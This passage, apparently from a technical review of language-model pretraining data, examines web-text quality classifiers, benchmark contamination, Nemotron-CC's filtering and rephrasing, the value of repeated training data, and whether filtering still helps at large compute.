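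The English part of the result contains a good deal of what The Pile's makers had collected by hand, including government documents, legal texts and papers from arXiv and scientific publishers. (It also contains hundreds of thousands of horse-racing records.)

Hugging Face compared datasets by training 1.67-billion-parameter models on 36 billion tokens. FinePDFs alone did about as well as a mixture of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. Combining FinePDFs with that mixture, in the right proportions, gave better results than either the mixture alone or the second version of Nemotron-CC. The models were about as small as those in DCLM's mixing test, but here adding text from PDFs to strongly filtered web pages helped. The two experiments used different tasks, and Hugging Face averaged ranks instead of scores, so its results show the order of the datasets but not the size of the differences. Still,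 they are a good reason not to treat DCLM's 1.2-point loss as a general rule.

FinePDFs also gives two cases where benchmarks may miss the value of specialised text. The team tried one classifier based on FineWeb-Edu's school-level prompt and another that gives its highest scores to advanced research and expert analysis. The school-level classifier worked best. The expert one barely improved on no filtering, and stricter cut-offs made it worse. The team suggests this may be because none of its tests covers graduate or expert knowledge. Similarly, deleting every table from the PDFs gave the best scores, but only two of the tasks involved reading tables. The team kept the tables and repaired the broken ones despite these scores, which seems sensible.

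The length of the documents may also help, but these tests could hardly measure that benefit. The longest 5% of FinePDFs documents have at least 68,000 characters, compared with 11,000 to 13,000 in the web datasets, and the test models could process only 4,096 tokens at a time.

### Do classifiers select text that resembles the tests?

Quality classifiers produced the largest gains in FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, but some of those gains could come from contamination, which occurs when training data contains benchmark questions or answers. A classifier can make contamination worse if it gives high scores to pages that contain test questions.

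Godey and colleagues tested this by hiding 35 benchmark questions, with their answer choices and solutions, among 99,965 FineWeb pages. They then ranked all 100,000 documents with four classifiers. DCLM's classifier put all 15 MMLU questions and all 10 GSM8K problems in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked them high, though less consistently. Gaperon's own classifier, which the team trained to recognise accurate, clear and well-written text in general, did not raise their rank much.

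Since DCLM keeps the top 10% of documents, a leaked test question that passes the filter becomes about ten times as common in the filtered data. The experiment used only 25 MMLU and GSM8K items, and real pages with leaked questions may be messier than these neat documents. It also didn't measure how many leaked questions the crawl contains.

To estimate that, Godey and colleagues searched for the exact wording of MMLU questions in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model trained partly on DCLM-Baseline. They found 24% of the questions, compared with 1% in the first OLMo's data. Some of these matches are uninformative, since a question like "Which of the following statements is true?" could appear anywhere. OLMo 2's 7B model was 6.2 points more accurate on the matched questions than on the others, but the first version of Gaperon's 8B model had the same gap, and every other model tested,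 including Llama 2, also had a gap. The matched questions may be easier, or the models may have seen them elsewhere, as Godey and colleagues acknowledge.

Li and colleagues had already tested whether leaked questions explained their own results. They looked for documents containing the last sentence of an MMLU question and at least one of its answer options, deleted the matching text, and trained a new 6.9-billion-parameter model on 276 billion tokens. MMLU accuracy was 52.7%, compared with 51.8% without the deletion. The same procedure for HellaSwag gave 78.4%, compared with 77.9%. If the original model had relied heavily on memorised questions, these scores should have fallen.

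The search flagged only 0.007% of DCLM-Baseline's 3.2 billion documents, but that is still over 200,000. It would miss reworded questions, and it left the rest of each page in place, including any explanation of the answer. The test is fairly strong evidence against simple copying, but it doesn't address the broader objection that the classifier selects text in the style of the benchmarks, which could raise scores without any leaked questions.

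HellaSwag shows how hard it is to separate the two. Some of its items come from the how-to site WikiHow and the rest from video captions. Godey and colleagues found that OLMo 2's 1B model got 72.4% of the WikiHow items right but 59.7% of the caption items. A web-trained model has probably read a lot of WikiHow, so it may do better on those items without having seen the test. The WikiHow items may also be easier.

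### What a classifier score measures

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, tested whether these filters make models better at predicting the classifier's "high-quality" reference text. It used 350-million-parameter models, several reference sets and different shares of a large web dataset. Stricter filtering usually improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, but prediction of the reference text usually improved only up to a point and then got worse. With two of the reference sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the reference text worse than models trained on unfiltered data. This is evidence against the assumption, often made by builders, that the classifier finds web pages similar to its reference text, because training on such pages should improve prediction of that text.

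The explanation lies in what a classifier learns when its task is to tell reference documents from ordinary web documents. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of document *x* in the reference set and *q*(*x*) its probability on the web, an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of both gives it the score

*p*(*x*) / (*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*)).

This score rises with the ratio *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), so a document scores high if it is much more common in the reference set than on the web, even if it is rare in both. Suppose that news-like articles make up 10% of the reference set and 5% of the web, while worked exercises make up 1% of the reference set and 0.01% of the web. The ratio is 2 for the articles and 100 for the exercises, which gives scores of 0.67 and 0.99. A strict filter keeps the exercises and drops the articles, although the reference set contains ten times as many articles. A model trained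 on the filtered data will predict most of the reference set badly.

Nait Saada and colleagues divided one reference set, KnowledgePile, into ten parts by classifier score. As they made the filter stricter, models steadily improved at predicting the highest-scoring part and became much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring one. In effect, the classifier filters the reference set as well as the web, and the parts it scores highest are also the most similar to the ARC-Easy benchmark.

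They also report that filtered web text beat "high-quality" text by 53.8% to 50.1% in one experiment. Both sets came from the same web data. The "high-quality" set was the top 20%, chosen by an earlier classifier, and the winning set was the top 1%, chosen by a second classifier. So the experiment compared a loose filter with a much stricter one and did not test books, papers or any other curated source.

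Most of the study's results come from very small models and a single test. They support the idea that part of the gain from classifiers comes from matching the benchmarks, but they don't show how large that part is for a model like DCLM's. Writing style also affects classifier scores. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, used a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49.

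## Does strict filtering leave enough text for large models?

FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline each discard about 90% of an already cleaned crawl, and most of what they keep is near-duplicate text. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing near copies across each whole dataset reduces DCLM-Baseline from 3.8 trillion tokens to about 1 trillion, and FineWeb-Edu from 1.3 trillion to about 0.2 trillion. These copies survived because both teams deduplicated parts of their data separately, which had worked better for FineWeb than deduplicating it all at once.

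Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, which have 8 to 405 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. To get that many tokens from DCLM-Baseline alone, a builder would have to go through the dataset four times. Because the dataset contains duplicates, the model would train on the average unique passage about 15 times. Builders reduce this repetition by adding other sources. The shortage is still likely to grow, because web text grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially, according to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025).

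### How often can a model reread the same text?

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models on repeated subsets of C4 and measured their loss, which shows how badly a model predicts unseen text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens. With more passes, the returns shrank. If a model sees *U* unique tokens once and then *R* more times, their fitted formula values the whole run at

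*U* + 15 × *U* × (1 − *e*^(−*R*/15))

fresh tokens. Four passes are then worth 3.7 passes of fresh text, and 16 passes are worth about 10.5. No number of passes is worth more than 16. By this formula, 15 trillion training tokens drawn from 1 trillion unique ones would be worth about 10 trillion fresh tokens. FineWeb-Edu's 0.2 trillion could never be worth more than 3.2 trillion, however long the training.

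The best number of passes over a dataset depends on the size of the model, though builders often treat four as a fixed limit. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that a second pass is worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. On a fixed dataset, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. In some runs, repetition left the model worse than a single pass would have, which the older formula can't represent.

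In their experiments, the extra loss from repetition depended on the number of extra passes multiplied by the model's parameters and divided by the unique tokens. For 15 passes through 1 trillion unique tokens, their fitted curve predicts an extra loss of about 0.002 bits per byte for an 8-billion-parameter model, which they could barely have detected. For a 405-billion-parameter model, it predicts about 0.13, which is a lot. These are rough extrapolations, because they fitted the curve to models of up to about 400 million parameters. The results still suggest that DCLM-Baseline may be large enough for a small model trained for a long time but much too small for the largest models.

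Copies in a crawl are also spread unevenly, with a few pages appearing many times. Chai and Xiong found that concentrating the same number of repeats on fewer samples raises the loss, so the real harm could be greater.

### How Nemotron-CC keeps more text

Su and colleagues at Nvidia built Nemotron-CC to get more unique text out of Common Crawl without lowering benchmark scores. They started from 99 snapshots, from 2013 to 2024, and removed near copies across all of them.

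Nemotron-CC uses jusText instead of trafilatura to extract text, because jusText keeps more of each page. On 13 snapshots, with the same heuristic filters applied after extraction, jusText gave 1,380 billion tokens and trafilatura 994 billion. FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated 104 billion of the jusText tokens as high quality, compared with 80 billion from trafilatura. Without the heuristic filters, the jusText figure rose to 127 billion, so the filters had been removing 23 billion tokens that the classifier rated highly.

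The team therefore applied the rules only to lower-quality text. In a test with 8-billion-parameter models, this gave 57.5% on MMLU, compared with 54.1% when the rules applied to all text and 55.5% with no rules. The average over the other tasks barely changed. These results are thin evidence that exempting the best text from the rules improves the data, but they suggest that it does no harm. The main purpose was to keep more of that text.

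Su and colleagues combined three classifiers to score documents. Two follow FineWeb-Edu's method and use the same 460,000 sample pages, but Mistral's 8x22B model and Nvidia's Nemotron-340B rated the pages instead of Llama 3, whose licence was a problem. The third is DCLM's fastText classifier. Each classifier gives every document a score from 0 to 19, with about 5% of documents at each score, and the document's final score is the highest of the three.

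The classifiers select quite different pages, and taking the highest score keeps a page that only one of them rates well. On one snapshot, only 10% of the documents chosen by either FineWeb-Edu's or DCLM's classifier were chosen by both. In a test on 13 snapshots, the combined method labelled 25% of the text as high quality, while single classifiers labelled 8% to 14%. Models trained on the larger selection did at least as well on average as those trained on the smaller ones.

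The team then tested how useful text with each score was for training. In each trial, they took an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on 900 billion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion, with about a third of the text coming from a single score. Text with a score of 19 was clearly the best, but scores from 12 to 18 gave almost the same results. The team used these trials to group the 20 scores into five levels.

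| Quality level | Scores | Unique real tokens | Rephrased tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 553 billion | 1,537 billion |
| Medium-high | 18 | 504 billion | None |
| Medium | 12–17 | 2,023 billion | None |
| Medium-low | 7–11 | 894 billion | None |
| Low | 0–6 | 402 billion | 336 billion |

The rephrased text comes from Mistral NeMo, an open model with 12 billion parameters. It rewrote low-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove errors and clutter. It rephrased high-quality pages to offer the same content in new words instead of repeating it. For these it produced Wikipedia-style versions, condensed versions, extracted knowledge and lists of facts, as well as questions with answers, which the team appended to the original passages. Nemotron-CC has 4.4 trillion unique real tokens and 1.9 trillion synthetic ones.

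Rephrasing improved average scores modestly. Su and colleagues started with a training mixture that repeated high-quality documents eight times. Replacing four of the eight copies with rephrased text raised the average score from 55.8% to 56.7%. Rephrasing the low-quality pages raised the average from 52.5% to 54.0%, although the MMLU score fell by about a point.

### Did the extra text help?

Su and colleagues compared the datasets by training 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. The dataset being compared made up 73% of each model's training mixture, and the rest was the same for every model. They also tested a high-quality subset of Nemotron-CC, made from the top-scoring real pages and the passages with questions and answers.

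| Crawl text | Total tokens | Unique real tokens | MMLU | Average of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 0.2 trillion | 42.9% | 53.2% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 53.4% | 57.0% |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 53.0% | 57.8% |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality subset | 1.1 trillion | 0.6 trillion | 59.0% | 60.1% |

The high-quality subset's lead on MMLU is large, but nearly half of the subset consists of passages with generated questions and answers, some of them multiple-choice like MMLU's. Practice with the format probably accounts for part of the gain. Su and colleagues did not test the question-and-answer text separately, so we can't tell how large that part is. Benchmark questions were also not removed from the dataset before release, nor were they removed from FineWeb-Edu or DCLM-Baseline.

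The full Nemotron-CC dataset has four times as much unique text as DCLM-Baseline and matched it on MMLU. That is a good result, since looser filtering might have lowered the score. But DCLM-Baseline has enough unique text for a model that trains on 730 billion tokens from the crawl, so this test can't show whether the extra text is useful.

In a longer test, Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens and compared it with Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on the same amount. Nvidia's model scored 70.3% on MMLU and Llama scored 65.3%. Averaged over ten tasks, including MMLU, the scores were 64.7% and 64.2%. The difference in averages comes entirely from MMLU, since both models average 64.1% on the other nine tasks.

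This run shows that Nemotron-CC can be part of a competitive training mixture. It is weak evidence that the additional unique text helped, because the team did not train a 15-trillion-token model on DCLM-Baseline for comparison. Only 7.2 trillion of the tokens came from Nemotron-CC, and the rest of the data also differed from Meta's. Repetition should also do the least damage to an 8-billion-parameter model, if Chai and Xiong's curve holds at that size. The case for Nemotron-CC is stronger for much larger models, which Su and colleagues didn't train.

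They also left the two lowest quality levels out of the 15-trillion-token run, which excluded about 30% of the real text they had kept.

### Is rephrased text still web-only?

The 4.4 trillion real tokens in Nemotron-CC are web-only in the same sense as DCLM-Baseline. The synthetic tokens seem better described as web-derived. Their subject matter comes from crawled pages, and the prompts instructed the model to keep to the source. But the wording comes from a model whose training data may include books and encyclopedias, and that model can add things the page never contained. A good score for the full dataset is therefore evidence about web text plus a rewriting model, which supports a weaker claim than RefinedWeb's.

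Su and colleagues did not check whether the rephrased text was factually correct or faithful to the original pages. Scores on some tasks fell after they rephrased low-quality pages, and they suggest that misinformation introduced by the rephrasing may be the cause. Rephrasing can also make a page look more reliable than its source, because it removes the bad grammar and clutter that might have marked the page as doubtful.

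### The best filter depends on compute

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), an Apple study, measured how the best cut-off changes with the amount of training. The researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to practice questions from ten benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. They then trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of Nemotron-CC and fitted curves to the results.

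Keeping 3% of the text was best at 10^20 operations of training compute, 10% at around 10^22 and 30% at 10^23. The fitted rule for the best percentage is 0.00004 × *C*^0.25, where *C* is the number of operations, so the percentage grows about 1.8 times with each tenfold increase in compute. The researchers think larger models can learn from noisier but more varied text.

Their main scaling runs stopped at 6 × 10^21 operations, so the 30% figure relies on extrapolation. The rule also assumes that model size grows with the training data. When they kept model size fixed and only trained for longer, the best cut-off loosened much more slowly. However, they assumed an unlimited supply of text. In practice, a builder with a strict filter would have to repeat documents, which is another reason to loosen the filter.

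In the same study, selecting text to suit a few benchmarks led to lower scores on others than using DCLM's classifier. With 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, selecting for the ten benchmarks produced an average score of 66.5% on them, compared with 64.8% for DCLM's classifier. On 39 other benchmarks, the targeted selection scored 44.2% and DCLM's scored 46.3%.

Builders can also keep more text by judging its quality differently. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, an Amazon study, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) combined three classifiers to divide a web dataset into 200 quality groups, much as Nvidia had done. They then took groups 191 to 199, just below the usual cut-off, and kept only pages whose content doesn't go out of date, such as scientific explanations and how-to guides. Training on these pages gave better results on reasoning and coding than training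 on the whole top group. This comparison slightly favors the lower groups, because the same filter also improved the top group. Still, the result shows that a single quality score can rank useful pages too low.

### Does unfiltered text win in the end?

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether a model developer with enough compute should filter at all. They couldn't train on the whole crawl, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM's 240-trillion-token pool. On the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions.

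| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left from 670 million |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | About 340 million |
| Repetition | 45.3% | About 300 million |
| English only | 28.2% | About 190 million |
| RefinedWeb's rules | 13% | About 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | About 14 million |

They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, often for many passes, and looked for the lowest loss each version could reach with any amount of compute. The loss was an average over C4, FineWeb-Edu and a synthetic dataset called Cosmopedia. With little compute, the unfiltered text did worst. With at least 330 million parameters and enough passes, it beat all five filtered versions. Results on three easy benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

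The obvious weakness of this comparison is that the filtered samples are small. DCLM's filter leaves about 14 million tokens, far too few for a model with a billion parameters, so the filtered sample would be expected to give worse results. Mohri and colleagues address this in an appendix by testing a DCLM-filtered sample of 100 million tokens. The unfiltered sample still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

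This reply is stronger than it may seem, because getting 100 million tokens through DCLM's filter takes nearly 5 billion tokens of raw text, so the filtered version had the advantage of a much larger source. But 100 million tokens is still very little for such models. The experiment shows that adding poor text can be better than repeating good text once the good text runs out, but not that poor text helps while good text is plentiful. The comparison also didn't test keeping most of the crawl and repeating the best parts more often, a compromise that many builders would prefer.

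Larger models tolerated junk text surprisingly well. Mohri and colleagues added web documents with all their words in random order, and models with 330 million parameters eventually did better with these documents than without them, except at the largest amount, where training was too short to tell. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still places "France" near "Paris", so a model can learn from it. Mohri and colleagues expect false statements in otherwise normal text to do more harm. If they are right, unchecked errors in rephrased pages could harm a large model more than the clutter that the rephrasing removed.

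Researchers estimated when filtering would stop helping for the full 240-trillion-token pool by measuring how much training it took for unfiltered text to give better results than text filtered with RefinedWeb's rules. For a 1-billion-parameter model, it took about one pass through a 670-million-token sample and ten through a 10-billion-token sample. Extrapolating with larger models gave an estimate of about 10^30 operations for the full pool. If the training made four passes through the pool, that much computation would imply a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The estimate covers only RefinedWeb's rules, so it doesn't show when unfiltered text would overtake DCLM's stricter filter.

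No current model is close to that. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the estimate, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer. Mohri and colleagues cite a forecast of 10^29 for the largest training runs in 2030, which would still be only a tenth of the estimate.

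Quality classifiers may stop being useful much sooner than basic cleaning. Under the Apple researchers' rule, a model trained with about 4 × 10^25 operations should use all of Nemotron-CC, but that dataset is already deduplicated English text, with rule-based filters applied to its weaker pages. Together, the two studies suggest that builders of the largest models should loosen their classifiers now but keep removing spam and duplicates for years. Both estimates rely on long extrapolations, so the exact thresholds deserve little trust.

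### Will the crawl stay available?

Builders may also lose access to text they want to keep. Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that Digital Content Next, a trade body for US publishers, demanded in June 2026 that Common Crawl stop scraping members' protected content and remove what it already holds. Many news sites already block Common Crawl's crawler, and its public list of opt-out requests includes the BBC, Reuters and *The Washington Post*. Removing pages from the archive wouldn't delete them from datasets builders have already downloaded, but it would make those datasets harder to reproduce and leave less professional journalism for new ones.
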